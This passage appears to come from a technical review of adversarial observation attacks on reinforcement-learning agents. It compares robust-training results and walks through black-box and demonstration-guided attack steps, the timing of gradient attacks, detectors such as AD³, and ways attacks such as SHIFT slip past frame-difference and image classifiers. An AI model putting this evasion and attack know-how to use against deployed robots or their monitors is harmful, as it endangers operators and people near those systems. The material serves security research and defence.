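However, the lowest of many averages is biased downwards. If 100 equally strong attacks are each run for 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 700 points, chance alone typically puts the lowest average about 250 points too low. Rerunning the strongest attack on new episodes removes this bias. Andam and colleagues reduce it by running 1,000 episodes per attack.

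They also report the average over the worst few per cent of attackers, which depends less on a single result and can change the ranking. In Walker2d, their own method has a higher minimum than the smoothness regulariser, but the regulariser has a higher average when more than the worst 2 per cent of attackers are included.

### Returns under attack in 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods train against an adversary that accounts for later rewards. ATLA, from the 2021 study, alternates between training the agent and the adversary, which takes extra interaction with the environment. VALT, from Nakanishi and colleagues, avoids that extra interaction by deriving the adversary from a SAC agent's own Q-function.

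Advis, from Andam and colleagues, reuses the episodes collected in ordinary training. It computes how likely each recorded action would have been under the worst perturbation and reweights the episode's return accordingly. If the perturbation makes each of ten consecutive actions 0.8 times as likely, their combined weight is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

The table shows the lowest average return under any attack in each study, at the usual budgets. The ATLA agents have recurrent memory and also use the smoothness regulariser.

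| Environment | PPO (2021) | SA-PPO (2021) | ATLA (2021) | VALT, two versions (2025) | Advis (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 4,806 | 4,647 and 3,584 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 1,772 | 3,212 and 2,986 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 3,239 | 3,442 and 4,981 | 2,155 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 3,765 | 1,487 and 2,757 | – |

Robust training clearly helps, but the columns can't be used to rank the methods because the tests were not equally hard. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while the 2021 study used hundreds. The choice of test can greatly affect the measured return. In Walker2d, PPO agents trained with the smoothness regulariser had a lowest return of 2,908 in the 2021 study, 281 in the 2025 study and 401 in the 2026 study. These were different agents, and the 2026 study used a newer version of the simulator, but the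 two later results suggest that the 2021 figure was too high.

Returns under attack also depend on the underlying algorithm. VALT's high returns in Hopper are largely due to SAC, since a vanilla SAC agent still earned 2,979 there under attack. Robust policies can also perform worse when there is no attack. Advis earned 2,600 in Hopper and 4,627 in Walker2d on clean observations, while agents with the smoothness regulariser earned 3,555 and 6,129 in the same study.

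## Judging what these results mean for agents in use

A low return under attack in a simulator does not show that anyone could attack a working robot the same way. A white-box per-step attacker needs the policy's weights, write access to the observations between the sensor and the network, time to compute a gradient at every control step, and a way to avoid detection. Developers testing their own agents have all the access they need and no reason to hide, but an outsider usually lacks the write access and often the weights.

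### Access to the weights

Outsiders have the weights if the developer publishes them, which is common in research. Tekgul and colleagues downloaded the Walker2d and Humanoid agents they attacked. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took the victim agents for four simulated tasks from another group's release. A company that runs an agent on its own servers has less reason to publish the weights, and if it doesn't, an attacker would have to steal them or attack without them.

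An attacker without access to a policy's weights can compute perturbations on a substitute policy. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who trains a policy to imitate the victim and then runs a white-box attack on the imitator. The attacker has to watch or query the victim to train the imitator.

The attack by Fan and colleagues requires even less, since the attacker has only recordings of safe behaviour and a copy of the task to practise in. It targets controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low, such as the number of time steps spent speeding.

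1. From 20 recorded episodes, the attacker fits a model f that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. The attacker trains a substitute policy π̂ in the copy of the task, along with a score ĉ that is low for observations from the recordings and high for observations that π̂ produces.
3. At each control step, the attacker uses 25 PGD steps to find the perturbation δ that maximises ĉ(f(o, π̂(o + δ))), where o is the true observation.
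4. The victim receives o + δ.

The model f receives the true observation, so the perturbation can raise the score only by changing the action. Zhang and colleagues made the same correction to the critic attack.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They drove it in segments of 300 steps and measured the share of steps in which it moved or turned too fast, also counting any steps it missed after leaving the track. The attack budget was 0.1 for each input.

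| Attack | Source of the gradient | Left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| MAD | Substitute policy | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Demonstration-guided | Attacker's own models | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Cost critic | Victim's critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| MAD | Victim's policy | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Demonstration-guided | Victim's policy | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

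MAD was less than half as effective without the victim's gradients. The demonstration-guided attack lost much less effectiveness, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The figures pool four sessions over two days, so battery charge or lighting may have affected some comparisons. Still, random noise of the same size never pushed the robot off the track, so the direction of the perturbation clearly mattered.

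Keeping the weights secret therefore offers only partial protection, and a smoother policy may offer more. In a simulated driving task, one version of the smoothness regulariser reduced the unsafe steps caused by the demonstration-guided attack from 96.8 per episode to 0.8. An attack that used the victim's gradients still caused only 7.5. However, the regularised agents earned lower returns when nobody attacked them, in one task 553 instead of 1,137.

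### Write access to the observation

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues object that an attacker usually cannot edit another agent's observations directly. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by stepping in front of the car, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data, but cannot alter other traders' orders.

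An attacker with write access could often do something worse. Tekgul and colleagues make this point about an agent's memory, and it also applies to a live camera feed, which the attacker could freeze or black out. They leave such crude attacks out of their study because a defender would easily notice them. Small perturbations are therefore mainly useful to an attacker who has broken into the input channel and wants to stay unnoticed. If the software rounds frames to 8 bits, the attacker also needs access to the data after that step to use the smallest perturbations.

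The robot experiment also required access to the policy's inputs. The policy received 130 numbers: measured speed, measured turning rate and 128 outputs of a network that compresses the camera image. Fan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had taken over the perception software, so they changed these numbers directly instead of trying to fool the camera. Some of the perturbed inputs may not correspond to any image the camera could take. The experiment shows that the attack works in a physical control loop once the attacker has this access, but it did not test whether an outsider could gain it.

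An attacker without write access to the victim's observations can still influence them by acting in the same environment. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to do this in two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker never stood up, yet it won 86 per cent of the games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. It won through what the runner observed rather than by getting in the runner's way. When the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker with a fixed, typical position, the runner won 99 per cent of the games against the same blocker.

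This attack needs neither the victim's weights nor write access to its inputs, but the opponent must train against a frozen copy of the victim. The opponents trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' own training. In a sumo game where falling over means losing, they beat two of the three victims less often than ordinary opponents did.

### Gradient time and control rates

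Generating a perturbation in time is the easiest requirement for an attacker to meet when the networks are small. In Pong, FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds, and Tekgul and colleagues measured about 16 milliseconds between frames after subtracting the agent's own response time. For the smaller PPO networks in Walker2d and Humanoid, FGSM took 0.31 to 0.35 milliseconds of the 7.9 available.

The table uses the slower of these times for each kind of network. It shows how many gradient steps fit into one control step if nothing else takes time.

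| Control rate | Time per step | Small MuJoCo network (0.35 ms) | Atari network (2.1 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 100 ms | 285 | 47 |
| 50 per second | 20 ms | 57 | 9 |
| 125 per second | 8 ms | 22 | 3 |
| 1,000 per second | 1 ms | 2 | 0 |

An attacker could run ten-step PGD at 125 control steps per second on the small network, but only at somewhat under 50 on the Atari network. Even when the computation fits within a control step, it delays the policy's observation. On a robot that has to react quickly, this delay may itself do harm or reveal the attack.

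Larger policies leave an attacker less time to compute a perturbation. A gradient step takes roughly as long as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward one. If a policy needs half of each control step to choose its action, an attacker with the same hardware cannot finish a gradient step before the control step ends. The attacker would need a faster machine close to the robot, or a perturbation computed in advance.

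A slow attack can still work if its perturbations remain useful for a while. Xiao and colleagues' method averages gradients over the first frames of an episode and reuses the result until the end. In Tekgul's tests, the computation took 5.3 seconds for a DQN agent in Pong, long enough for the agent to make about 80 decisions. Universal perturbations avoid this delay because the attacker computes them before the episode.

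### Avoiding detection

Many agents probably run without a monitor designed to detect perturbed observations. Such a monitor can check for unusual inputs or unusual behaviour. Tekgul and colleagues' detector, AD³, checks only the agent's actions.

1. The agent plays 12 episodes in a safe setting, and the detector estimates how likely each action is to follow each other action.
2. The agent plays 24 more safe episodes. At each step, the detector computes the KL divergence between the current episode's action pattern and the learned one. The largest divergence becomes the threshold.
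3. In use, the detector skips the first 400 steps, when the pattern is still unstable, and then raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold over a window of 200 steps.

In Pong, AD³ detected five kinds of attack on DQN, PPO and A2C agents without a missed attack or a false alarm. In Freeway, it did so in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack, but it missed half of the episodes under one of the attacks on PPO. It was also less reliable in Breakout, where attacked episodes often ended too soon.

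The delay limits what such a detector can prevent. If each step lasts four frames, the first 400 steps take 27 seconds. A Pong player can stop the match after that and avoid losing, but a walking robot may already have fallen.

Tekgul and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They expect that perturbing fewer frames would help the attacker hide but weaken the attack. The attack may weaken only slightly if the attacker picks the right frames, since Kos and Song's attack did a lot of damage when it perturbed about a tenth of the frames in Pong.

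Other detectors compare the observation with a prediction of it. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then checks whether the predicted and received frames lead to different Q-values. It kept a DQN agent's return in Pong at 21 under FGSM, even at a budget of 0.05, but the return was about −21 under a universal perturbation built from averaged gradients. One likely reason is that the same perturbation is present in every earlier frame, so it also affects the prediction.

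*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* tested two simpler detectors in Freeway that raise an alarm when consecutive frames differ more than usual. Neither detector caught PGD at 1/255, but both caught it at 15/255. Both also caught an attack with the cross-entropy loss at 1/255, so a small budget does not guarantee that an attack stays hidden. The paper reports only whether each attack was detected, and without the rate of false alarms, an operator cannot tell whether these detectors would be usable.

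An operator who monitors only the reward can miss a dangerous attack. In a driving simulator, Fan and colleagues raised the average number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes an attack on teams of agents that is designed to cause as many safety violations as possible while keeping the loss of reward below a set limit. Both attacks would look weak if judged by return, the usual measure in Atari and MuJoCo tests.

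### Reasons to run the test anyway

Sensors make errors even if nobody can edit the input. Zhu and colleagues use the norm bound to represent sensor error or uncertainty in the estimated state, and Schott and colleagues describe attacks as simulated worst cases for building more robust agents. On this view, an attack is only a way to search for harmful errors.

Gradient attacks find errors that random noise would almost never produce. If each of Walker2d's 17 inputs has an independent error that is equally likely to be +ε or −ε, the chance that all 17 have the signs FGSM would choose is 1 in 131,072. At 125 control steps per second, a full match occurs about once every 17 minutes, and two in a row only about once every four years, whereas a per-step attack produces one at every step. Errors can do harm without matching all the signs, but for the 28,224 inputs of an Atari stack, even a rough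 match is extremely unlikely.

Real sensor errors often persist. A badly calibrated joint sensor may read too high for weeks. For this kind of fault, a tester should search for the most harmful set of constant errors, each within its sensor's tolerance, which amounts to a universal perturbation with a separate budget for each input. This test is more realistic than a per-step attack, and a low return under it would be a practical reason to recalibrate the sensors or retrain the policy.

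Another argument for white-box tests is that an ideal white-box attack would set an upper bound on the damage weaker attackers can do, since an attacker can always ignore extra information. Zhu and colleagues call white-box attacks a tool for security auditing because weaker tests may miss vulnerabilities. But actual white-box attacks do not set an upper bound. In 7 of 15 simulated conditions, the demonstration-guided attack caused more safety cost than two attacks that used the victim's own critics. On the robot, it caused almost three times as much safety cost as the critic-based attack. Fan and colleagues explain that the critic was nearly flat within the perturbation budget and that its gradient mainly made the robot slow down.

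A policy that keeps its return under several strong white-box attacks will probably withstand weaker attackers with the same perturbation budget. A policy that fails may still be safe in practice if no real attacker can meet the attack's requirements. Neither result applies to input changes outside that budget.

### Blur, rotation and other natural changes

The norm of a perturbation is a poor measure of its realism. Tilting a camera slightly can change a pixel at the edge of an object by more than 100 grey levels, far beyond any usual budget. An attack that changes pixels by only one grey level fits within the budget, but no ordinary fault would produce the particular pattern it computes.

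*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compares the Carlini-Wagner attack with simple image changes that require no knowledge of the policy. The values below are impacts, from 0 (no loss in score) to 1 (the worst possible score).

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.995 | 0.928 | 0.567 |
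| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.0 | 0.951 | 0.663 |
| Blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.589 |
| Rotation | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.99 | 0.942 | 0.581 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.0 | 0.935 | 0.623 |

The natural changes did about as much harm as the computed perturbations, and much more in JamesBond. In BankHeist, the change was a rotation of only 1.4 degrees, which moves the corners of an 84 by 84 frame by about one and a half pixels. Operators are far more likely to encounter a slightly tilted camera than an attacker who computes gradients.

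Korkmaz also measured how different the altered frames look, using LPIPS, which compares the activations of an image network and agrees fairly well with human judgement. In all five games, rotation changed the frames less by this measure than the Carlini-Wagner attack did, but blur changed them more in BankHeist and TimePilot.

Some of the changes were obvious. In Riverraid, the brightness change multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. On a scale from 0 to 255, this turns every value below 115 black and every value above 220 white. The angles and other settings also differ between games, which suggests that someone chose them for their effect. Carlini-Wagner is also a fairly weak attack to compare against, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, even if the new action does little harm. The results show that ordinary changes can ruin these agents'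 performance, but not that such changes are as harmful as the best gradient attack.

The entry for rotation in TimePilot is doubtful. Its raw score of 3,150 is the lowest of all the changes, but its impact of 0.581 is one of the lowest. That impact would fit a score of about 3,950.

Training against small perturbations may not help with natural changes. Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than vanilla agents to several of them. The results in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* are more mixed. In Pong, changing the brightness and contrast reduced the vanilla DQN agent's return to −21, while the SA-DQN agent still scored 11. Both agents lost almost every point under blur, rotation and shifting. In Freeway, SA-DQN did better than vanilla DQN under blur (27 points compared with 18) but worse under rotation (21 compared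 with 26.6). A tester should therefore test these changes separately, which requires no gradients and only a few lines of code.

### SHIFT and changes of meaning

The same 2025 paper also criticises norm-bounded attacks because they don't change what a scene contains. Even at 15/255, PGD noise leaves every pedestrian in a driving scene in place, so a defence can remove the noise and recover the true scene. The paper's own attack, SHIFT, changes the content by removing a pedestrian from the image.

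SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. The attacker trains it on normal play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, gradients from the victim steer each generated frame towards one that makes the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to reconstruct normal frames, keeps the result realistic. SHIFT-O continues from the true history, while SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the victim has already received, creating a consistent but imaginary episode.

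The main comparison used a Freeway agent with a defence called DP-DQN, which cleans its observations with a diffusion model of its own:

| Attack | Return | Actions changed | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

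SHIFT clearly did more damage than PGD to the defended agent, but it had no such advantage against agents without a defence. In Pong, PGD at 1/255 and both versions of SHIFT reduced a vanilla PPO agent's return to −21. When a diffusion-based defence called DMBP cleaned that agent's observations, its return was 20.8 under PGD, −12.3 under SHIFT-O and −20.0 under SHIFT-I.

PGD may not have been as strong as it could be against the defended agents. Multiplying its budget by 15 did not make it change more actions, which suggests the attack was failing. A denoiser adds randomness and a long chain of computation, and both can hide useful gradients. An attack that averages gradients over several runs of the denoiser would be a fairer test of whether norm-bounded noise is easier to defend against.

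SHIFT also measures something different from PGD at 1/255. PGD at that size leaves the correct action recognisable, so a failure is a fault of the policy. But if a SHIFT attack makes an observation convincingly show an empty road, driving on is the right response to that observation, and smoothing the policy would not help. An agent can resist such an attack only by using other information, such as a second sensor or its memory of earlier frames.

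Similarity scores, like norms, do not measure whether the important part of a frame is correct. SHIFT-O's frames were more similar to the true frames than PGD's were at 1/255, although SHIFT is designed to change what the frames mean. When one car moves in Freeway, most of the screen stays the same, so a score averaged over the whole image hardly changes.

SHIFT evaded both detectors that compare consecutive frames. It also evaded a classifier for images made by diffusion models, which recognised about 98 per cent of ordinary generated Pong frames but only 3 to 4 per cent of SHIFT's. The classifier was trained on ordinary generated frames, so one trained on SHIFT's output might do better.

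SHIFT requires more access and more time than PGD. It took about 0.2 seconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, compared with 0.02 seconds for ten-step PGD. The paper describes this as fast enough for real-time use, but an Atari agent that decides every fourth frame makes three decisions in that time. The attacker must also be able to replace whole frames, and with that access could replay a recording instead. Comparing SHIFT with replayed frames would show how much the diffusion model adds.

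### Openly released robot policies and deployed agents

The white-box assumption is realistic when an operator runs an unmodified copy of a released robot policy, because an attacker can download the same weights. If the operator has trained the policy further, the published weights are less useful to an attacker, and the outcome of an attack would be hard to predict. Against one of Kalra and colleagues' robot-arm policies, perturbations computed on a policy from a separate training run worked in two tasks and failed in the third. Further training from the published weights probably changes a policy less than a new run would, so perturbations may carry over more often.

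Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are an obvious next target because some developers publish their weights. Fan and colleagues leave them to future work. Results from small networks do not carry over directly, since these models are much larger and computing their gradients takes longer. They often output several actions at once, which would give an attacker more time to compute each perturbation and make each mistake last longer.

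None of the studies discussed here documents a per-step gradient attack on a deployed agent. They attacked game-playing agents, simulated robots and one laboratory robot whose perception software the researchers controlled. Such attacks on deployed agents may still have happened, because an operator might not notice or report one. For most operators, a tilted camera or a badly calibrated sensor is a more likely cause of failure. Securing the input channel protects against frozen and replayed frames as well as gradient attacks.
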